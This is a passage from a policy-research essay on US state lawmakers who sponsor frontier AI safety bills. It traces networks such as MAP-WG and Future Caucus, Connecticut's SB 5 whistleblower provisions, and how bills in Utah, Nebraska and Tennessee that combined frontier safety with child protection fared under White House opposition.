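It is unclear who has convened MAP-WG since the Forum left. AI CERTs, a certification company, claims that Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy took over, but Princeton's own announcement doesn't support that. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, described the first meeting of an "inaugural" forum for legislators that September and did not mention MAP-WG. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* also called it a new group. Princeton's forum, like MAP-WG, follows the Chatham House Rule and has a steering committee of legislators, which may explain the confusion. But MAP-WG's members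 were still organising in May, months before Princeton's forum first met.

### How many frontier sponsors were members

The open letter has 62 signatories from 32 states. The nine named frontier sponsors include one of the signatories, Bores, and none of the ten lawmakers on the steering committee.

The table does not yet include the lead sponsors of four more frontier bills. At most two of them could be signatories, if everyone stayed in the same chamber. Nobody from Nebraska signed, and Tennessee's bill is a House bill, while the state's only signatory was a senator. Abdelnasser Rashid in the Illinois House and Michael Moore in the Massachusetts Senate both signed, and each could have led his state's bill. Fewer than a third of the group's members signed the letter, so some of the other eight named sponsors may also have belonged to the group without signing.

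One of the 62 signatories (1.6%) led a frontier bill, compared with eight of roughly 7,340 other state legislators (about 0.1%). Signatories were about 15 times as likely to lead one, but that ratio depends on a single person. Lawmakers joined the group out of an interest in AI, so the ratio would also be high if the group had no effect. Membership shows that a lawmaker had contact with the group's experts and ideas, but not that the contact had any effect.

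The group is unlikely to have led Bores to frontier risk, because he sent the developers his first draft of RAISE in August 2024, four months before the letter. He may have joined the group earlier, but he already had a computer science degree and California's SB 1047 to use as a model. He is also more likely to have taught other members about machine learning than to have learned about it from them.

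The most active members are a better test because they probably spent the most time in the group's sessions. Several had led major bills on automated decisions, including Rodriguez in Colorado and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a signatory from California. Neither is known to have led a frontier bill. New York Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who was on the steering committee, was still working on present harms in 2026, when she introduced a bill on automated hiring tools (LexBlog, 2026).

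This looks like anchoring, but it has simpler explanations. Rodriguez's law was under attack almost as soon as it passed, and in 2026 he himself filed the bill to replace it. Bauer-Kahan and Gonzalez each had a colleague who was already leading a frontier bill, so a second bill would have added little. Frontier bills need few sponsors, and a lawmaker can support one without leading it.

### Maroney's five bills

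Maroney is the most useful member to follow, because he chaired the steering committee and eventually put frontier provisions into law. His main bills on privacy and AI were:

| Year | Bill | Main subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Connecticut Data Privacy Act | Personal data | Became law |
| 2023 | SB 1103 | State agencies' use of AI | Became law after losing most of its wider AI rules |
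| 2024 | SB 2 | High-risk AI systems and discrimination; deepfakes | Passed the Senate only |
| 2025 | SB 2 | High-risk AI systems | Passed the Senate only |
| 2026 | SB 5 | Chatbots, social media, hiring, labelling of AI content, frontier whistleblowers | Signed May 27, 2026 |

Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto both versions of SB 2, and the House never took them up. SB 5 had 39 sections on separate subjects instead of one set of rules for all high-risk systems. The House passed it 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Lamont then signed it, according to National Law Review's *SB 5* (2026).

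#### The frontier section

The frontier provisions are in Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), between sections on AI subscription terms and a plan to let companies test products under lighter rules. Section 2 bars developers above the usual computing threshold from punishing employees for activity that the state's general whistleblower law covers. Employees who work on the most serious risks get further protection if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The developer must also tell these employees about their rights.

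By January 1, 2027, large developers, defined by the same revenue test as in California, must also set up a process for these employees to report such dangers anonymously. The company must keep the employee informed about its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses.

The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, while California, New York and Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation of their frontier laws. The earlier table left Maroney out because SB 5 puts no wider safety duties on developers, although LexBlog lists the bill under frontier models. Counting it would make Maroney the second frontier sponsor among the signatories and the only one on the steering committee.

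#### Where the text came from

Much of Section 2 closely follows California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed the previous September. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that SB 53 covers whistleblowers in a separate section from safety frameworks and incident reports. Connecticut adopted similar whistleblower provisions but not the frameworks or incident reports. Both states use the same threshold for catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises California for protecting only employees who deal with a short list of safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a fatal loss of control. Connecticut's list is nearly the same.

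The changes between drafts also suggest copying. An early text from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) defined catastrophic risk in terms of a "foundation model". The final version uses "frontier model", as does the California definition quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). But Section 2 never defines "frontier model". Unlike California's law, it puts the computing threshold in the definition of a developer, as Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* points out. Somebody seems to have changed the term without adding its definition.

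Connecticut left out one part of California's definition of catastrophic risk, a model evading its developer's control. Loss of control appears only in the list that determines which employees get the extra protection.

#### How Maroney explained it

When Lamont signed the bill, Maroney said 70% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot in the past month and mentioned reports of chatbots encouraging suicide, according to WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026). Those remarks don't show why he wanted a section on frontier developers or whether it was his idea. He wrote the bill with the governor's office and Attorney General William Tong, so either could have proposed it.

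The learning view would need evidence that Maroney's earlier work had taught him about catastrophic risk, such as a MAP-WG session on the subject or a statement that he had come to see whistleblowers as a way to detect dangerous models. His record shows that he learned how to pass an AI bill after two failures, which may be why he chose a modest frontier section. Whistleblower protection was a part of SB 1047 that even Lofgren and Anna Eshoo supported.

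To conclude that his anchoring loosened, we would need to know that his work on discrimination once led him to dismiss or overlook frontier risk, and that he later changed his mind. He named discrimination as his main concern in 2024, but that doesn't mean he rejected other concerns. Lamont's veto threats are enough to explain why he gave up a bill centred on discrimination.

Copying is the best-supported explanation for SB 5, since it requires only similar wording and the right order of events, and the bill has both. It is also the explanation that reveals the least about what Maroney believes, because a bill with 39 sections can include a borrowed one that nobody feels strongly about. Copying is still compatible with some learning, since he had spent three years running a group that encouraged lawmakers to use what worked elsewhere.

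His next bills should make this clearer. In September 2026 he and Representative Roland Lemar, who also signed the open letter, became co-chairs of a new AI working group in the Connecticut legislature (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting*, 2026). If he uses the group to prepare a bill on safety frameworks and incident reports, the learning view would look stronger, although the summer's incidents could also explain such a bill.

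### Other networks of lawmakers

Several members of the National Conference of State Legislatures' task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy also joined MAP-WG. Pluribus News reports that the task force published a primer on state AI regulation in 2023. The primer's subject is too broad to show whether the task force discussed frontier models, so the task force can't serve as a comparison.

A smaller network has a higher share of frontier sponsors. In October 2025, Future Caucus, an organisation for young lawmakers, announced a task force on state AI policy with six Democrats and six Republicans (*Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy*, 2025). At least two of the 12, Bores and Doug Fiefia of Utah, have led frontier bills. Fiefia co-chaired the task force with Monique Priestley of Vermont, who had signed MAP-WG's letter.

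The timing suggests influence more strongly here than in MAP-WG. Bores had just got RAISE through the legislature when he joined, and Fiefia's frontier bill, HB 286, was before Utah's legislature a few months later, so Fiefia could have learned about frontier bills from Bores. But Future Caucus chose members with experience of technology and regulation, so both men may have been likely sponsors anyway. Lawmakers in Illinois, Nebraska and Tennessee also had bills early in 2026 that, like Fiefia's, combined frontier safety and child protection. This suggests that his bill is more likely to have come from a shared draft than from a conversation with Bores.

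Sponsors of the enacted frontier laws have since formed their own connection. In September 2026 Wiener, Bores, Andrew Gounardes, Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech called on AI companies to agree on limits to the pace of development, with independent checks. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) describes the five as the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest frontier AI safety laws. Maroney was not among them. All five had already passed their laws by then, so this connection can't explain why they sponsored them.

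## What happens when frontier safety and child protection share a bill

Early in 2026, lawmakers in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois filed bills that combined frontier safety duties with child-protection duties. A legislator who had never thought about engineered viruses could vote for one of these bills to protect children from chatbots. That might get frontier duties through a chamber that would otherwise ignore them. But child safety might also draw most of the attention, so that hardly anyone examines the frontier duties and they are the first to be cut when somebody objects. The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills all failed, and Illinois enacted a different frontier bill, but amendments and debates show which parts lawmakers were willing to give up.

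### Two plans in one text

HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), is a good example of the design. It would have required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a public safety plan, and it used the same computing, revenue and harm thresholds as California's SB 53. The plan was much like the safety frameworks in the three enacted laws and had to cover outside checks, risk review before release, and the dangers of models used inside the company.

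A developer also needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The plan covered the risk of the chatbot treating even one minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress.

The child protection plan repeats much of the wording of the public safety plan, with "child safety" in place of "catastrophic". It has seven items where the public safety plan has ten, and leaves out internal use, the review before release and the protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The drafters probably started with a frontier bill and added child protection to it. Some of the details suit children badly. Developers would have had 24 hours to warn the authorities about a "critical safety incident" that put lives at imminent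 risk, but that term mostly covered stolen models and catastrophes. A developer that found its chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm would usually have had 15 days to report it. The bill would have placed no duties on a company that ran a companion chatbot but had not trained a frontier model.

Nebraska and Tennessee avoided that last gap by putting the child-protection duties on chatbot providers as a separate group.

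| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who needed a child protection plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Rep. Doug Fiefia (R) | Large frontier developers with a chatbot used by 1 million people a month | No House vote; session ended March 6 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Sen. Tanya Storer (R) | Providers of chatbots with 10 million monthly US users | Committee replaced the text with a chatbot bill; legislature dropped it on April 17 |
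| Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Rep. Jason Zachary (R), Sen. Ken Yager (R) | Providers of chatbots with 1 million monthly users and $25 million in yearly revenue (as amended) | House passed an amended version 94–0; Senate bill died in April |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen (D) | Developers, with an outside auditor | Went to a Senate panel in February; Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |

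The table adds three Republicans to the nine frontier sponsors counted earlier, for a total of seven Democrats and five Republicans. Every Republican except Sarah Lightner of Michigan led a combined bill. The enacted laws in California, New York and Illinois, all led by Democrats, have no child protection plan. So adding child safety seems to go with Republican sponsorship, though the sponsors may have received similar drafts. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project publicly supported the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

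### Doug Fiefia before HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman, Utah, worked in technology sales at Google before entering politics. *He once worked for Big Tech* (Beal-Cvetko, 2025) reports that he left because he was uneasy about how much the company knew about its users and what it did with the information. In 2025, his first session in the House, he passed HB 418, which lets people delete their data from a social media platform or move it to another, and requires platforms to let their users communicate with users of other platforms.

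Some of Fiefia's colleagues couldn't follow the technical parts of HB 418. He told them it was like keeping your phone number when you change providers, and the bill passed almost unanimously. The earlier table left his record blank. HB 418 is about social media rather than AI, so he belongs in the same group as Andrew Gounardes.

Fiefia's account of his interest in AI partly fits the learning view. In the same interview, he said governments had reacted too late to social media and that "too many people will get hurt" if they did the same with AI. But he traced his distrust of technology companies to his time at Google, before he had sponsored any bills, so that job could have led him to both bills.

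### HB 286 in the Utah House

Fiefia published HB 286 on January 19, 2026, the day before the session opened. He was also preparing a second bill, HB 438, which dealt only with companion chatbots. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, told Deseret News (2026) that senators would probably support the chatbot bill because it was consumer protection. He was worried that HB 286 might influence how companies built future models, and said Utah had always wanted a "super light touch" on development.

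A House committee heard HB 286 on January 27. Fiefia presented it with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had been talking to people at AI companies for a film he was writing. The committee approved a revised version 8 to 0, with two members absent, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026).

On February 5 the bill came up on the House floor, and the majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, meaning to put it on hold. A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Cullimore a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The office said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called the bill "unfixable". It gave no legal argument and asked for no amendments.

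The memo of February 12 can't have caused Snider's motion, which PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) both date to February 5. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* wrongly puts the memo a few days before the motion. Private pressure might have caused the motion. Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* cites a source who said officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill, and had told him nothing he could do would satisfy them. Those conversations probably began around the end of January.

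In February Fiefia was still conciliatory, saying he expected a "future partnership and dialogue", according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). By late March he was blaming the administration for the bill's failure to reach a vote, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The earlier table lists HB 286 as withdrawn, based on one account of what he did. The legislative record shows that the House sent the bill to the Rules Committee on March 3 and that it had not passed when the session ended three days later.

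Republican leaders' reasons for stopping the bill were mostly about its frontier half. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, had signed a letter in 2025 opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, according to FOX 13's *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill*. But he sympathised with the White House over this bill because he thought it told the federal government "what to do on national security", according to Cabrera (2026) in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, also said the White House had national security concerns. He did not explain them to KUER, but they are very unlikely to have been about the bill's plan to protect teenagers from chatbots.

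Governor Spencer Cox defended the states' right to regulate AI, but he too separated the two subjects. He said that developing a model to compete with China was "one thing", but that selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state" would make him get involved.

HB 438, Fiefia's chatbot bill, got much further. It passed the House 68 to 1 on February 20 (PRIA, *H.B. 438*, 2026) but fell three votes short in the Senate on March 5 (Nally, *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, 2026). So a child safety bill could fail even without frontier duties attached.

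### What Fiefia emphasised

Most of the detail in HB 286 concerns catastrophic risk. Besides the longer plan, developers would have had to report to the state every three months on the catastrophic risks of models they used internally. The bill had no similar requirement for child safety.

Fiefia's press release, reprinted by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, gives frontier safety and child protection about equal space and repeatedly mentions children and public safety together. It quotes Doris on "major risks from AI" and Adam Billen of Encode on families who had already suffered tragedies. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

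When Fiefia spoke to colleagues, he talked mainly about children. He chose to open his committee presentation with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine's family is suing OpenAI and alleges that the chatbot encouraged him. Ginos (2026) quotes Fiefia on the case at length in *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety*, and UPR reports that he told the story again on the House floor. Neither quotes him on weapons or cyberattacks. A full recording might be more balanced, since reporters would naturally quote him on a boy's death rather than on a clause about model weights.

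The story is more relevant to frontier risk than it seems. Fiefia argued that the company had rushed out a model to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. Frontier bills exist largely because their supporters expect companies to do the same with more dangerous models. A colleague who accepted his account of Raine's death would have had a reason to want both plans, but she would not have heard why anyone thinks an AI model could help kill more than 50 people, or whether a published plan would prevent it.

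Many of the bill's supporters described it the same way. The Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) explains it to parents entirely in terms of children. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also works on frontier safety, titled its statement *White House pressures Utah to drop kids AI safety bill*. Cabrera reports that bereaved parents from the group ParentsRISE! wrote to the governor that "the risks posed by AI are not hypothetical". This was a strong reply to the word "hypothetical", which Zoe Lofgren had used against SB 1047, but the parents' evidence was about children harmed by technology and doesn't resolve her doubts about mass casualties.

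### Nebraska

Tanya Storer introduced LB 1083, a bill "relating to consumer protection", with Senator Bosn on January 15. It required much the same frontier plan as Utah's bill, and set fines of up to $1 million for large frontier developers but only $50,000 for chatbot providers.

Nobody testified against LB1083 at its February hearing. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists seven supporters besides Storer. Doris was the only one from an AI safety group. Two represented Mothers Against Media Addiction, one the Nebraska Family Alliance, one the state's Catholic conference and one the attorney general, and one spoke for himself. That coalition seems very unlikely to have supported a bill about computing thresholds, so its presence is good evidence that child safety can bring in allies.

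On March 24 the committee advanced the bill 7 to 0, but its amendment replaced the entire text with another senator's chatbot bill, the Saving Human Connection Act. That act would have required companies with human-like chatbots to put users' interests ahead of profit and keep minors away from human-like features. The amendment removed both Storer's child protection plan and her public safety plan, and the new text still dealt with children but no longer addressed catastrophic risk.

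The family alliance and the Catholic conference had also testified for the other chatbot bill. They could get most of what they wanted without the frontier half, so they had little reason to fight for it. The replacement did not pass either. On April 14, the governor signed the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which contains a separate act on the safety of conversational AI. The legislature dropped LB 1083 three days later, and Nebraska ended the session with a chatbot law but no frontier law.

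Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reports that White House officials had contacted Nebraska lawmakers to push for changes. It doesn't establish that the officials asked for this amendment, and the committee could have had its own reasons for preferring it.

### Tennessee

In Tennessee, the link between the White House and the amendments is much clearer. Axios reports that Ken Yager told a Senate committee on April 7 that SB 2171 "was amended at the suggestion of the White House". A phone call that morning had led to another amendment deleting parts of the bill. Yager assured colleagues that the bill now regulated "only chatbots" and no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer.

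Other accounts of the bill don't match his. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes a text that still required plans for catastrophic risk but defined that risk more narrowly. A summary in BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) also includes those plans. The accounts may describe different versions, since the Senate had further amendments dated April 10 and 14, and the House adopted a third amendment on April 16 before passing its own bill. So it is unclear whether the 94 representatives who voted yes were voting for any frontier safety duties.

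Either child safety had replaced the frontier duties, or the duties were still in the bill and a sponsor was getting them passed by telling colleagues they weren't there. That tactic might work once, but it would leave few legislators who understood the frontier provisions or felt bound to defend them.

Earlier votes are better evidence that the combination helped. Between March 18 and 30, three House panels approved HB 1898 by 7–0, 20–0 and 11–0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The frontier duties were almost certainly still in the bill then. By that point, Bos (2026), in *Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898*, had opposed the bill for the trade group NetChoice while agreeing that children needed protection online. The Senate sent its version back to committee on April 15, and it died there. Tennessee did pass a law to study how it might regulate AI systems and chatbots, according to the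 State of Tennessee's list of new laws.

### Whether child safety helped or displaced the frontier duties

Early on, being paired with child safety helped frontier safety duties get a Republican sponsor, supportive witnesses and unanimous committee votes. The pairing didn't protect those duties once the White House objected, and when legislators dropped them, they still had popular child safety provisions to fall back on.

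The child-safety exception in President Trump's December 2025 order may have encouraged legislators to add child protection plans to frontier bills, because the plans could make the bills look safer. StateScoop reports that Doris told Tennessee's AI Advisory Council that the bill fell within the exceptions for child safety and transparency. But the exception may also have encouraged legislators to cut the bill down to its child-safety provisions, which was an easy way to satisfy the White House. In Utah, the exception did not protect the bill.

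The frontier duties in the failed bills might not have passed on their own either. Lightner's bill in Michigan has no child protection plan, and it has stalled too. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws without child protection plans, but Democrats run those states and had little reason to give way to the White House. A combined bill can also pass, as Connecticut's SB 5 did with a small frontier section.

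Reports of the hearings contain very little discussion of catastrophic risk, which supports the worry about scrutiny. Scott Wiener had to defend the evidence behind SB 1047 and its tests and liability rules, while Fiefia seems to have had to answer whether his bill affected AI development at all. However, Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, told Deseret News that Fiefia's bills rested on "speculative fears", which was the old objection, and on the experience of a few unrepresentative users, which was a new objection prompted by the addition of child protection.

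Some supporters of frontier safety laws kept backing them after the White House objected. In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers complained to Trump about pressure on Utah and other states. According to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), they defended laws on risks at "leading AI labs" as well as protection for young people. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told NPR that selling advanced chips to China was a greater danger to national security than Fiefia's bill. However, signing a letter or giving an interview is much easier than passing an amendment.

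### Why Illinois left out child protection

Illinois, by contrast, kept the frontier duties. Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech, who led SB 315, had considered child protection, since both had led versions of SB 3261, which included a child protection plan. Edly-Allen's other frontier bill, SB 3312, had no such plan. The text that became SB 315 in May kept the outside audit from SB 3261 but not its child protection duties.

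Neither sponsor has publicly given a reason. They most likely wanted to stay close to the California and New York laws, as industry lobbyists had urged. A child protection plan would have set Illinois apart, and the bill might have lost some of its support from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the audit also set Illinois apart, so matching the other states can't have been the sponsors' only concern. They may also have thought chatbots belonged in a separate bill, as in New York.

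Illinois shows that lawmakers don't always keep the child protection half of a combined bill. Which half they drop seems to depend on whose agreement they need. In Tennessee, they needed the agreement of a White House that opposed state rules for frontier developers. In Illinois, they needed it partly from a group of companies that could accept frontier rules they already faced elsewhere.

### A sponsor's argument and a sponsor's beliefs

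Fiefia may have talked about Adam Raine because he cares most about children, or because he was worried about catastrophe and picked the story most likely to move a committee. His speeches would be the same either way. According to PYMNTS, he was running for the state Senate in 2026, which also gave him an electoral reason to choose a popular argument. Secure AI Project and Encode had commissioned a poll in which 90% of Utah voters supported requiring developers to "manage critical risks and protect children". Because that finding combines both aims, it can't show how many voters cared about managing critical risks.

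We can learn a little more from his choice of bills. A lawmaker concerned only with chatbots could have stopped at HB 438, which regulated them directly and had better prospects. Fiefia also took on HB 286, and kept defending it after the White House called him. In his 2025 interview he had already wondered what AI would look like "used by the wrong hands", which sounds more like a worry about misuse than about companion chatbots. But after the session he told Nally that he wanted "thoughtful protections in place for consumers", which doesn't suggest that pandemics were his main concern.

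Storer's record leans more clearly towards public safety. She named LB 1083 her priority bill and also proposed an interim study of what Nebraska should do about AI's "risks to public safety". The study is listed in Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, and its title doesn't mention children.

Better evidence would come from a sponsor having to choose between keeping the frontier duties and passing the bill. Fiefia's answer would have been informative if the White House had offered to accept HB 286 without the public safety plan, but it apparently made him no offer. He plans to bring the bill back, and keeping the frontier duties in it against the same opposition would be a good sign that he believes in them. A bill with only the child protection plan would be harder to interpret, because he might have changed his priorities or just learned what can pass.

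Early drafts and emails could be better evidence than speeches of who decided to combine the public safety and child protection plans. If the first draft Fiefia received already had both, the combination was probably the advocates' idea. If it had only one of them and he asked for the other, his request would show what he thought was missing.
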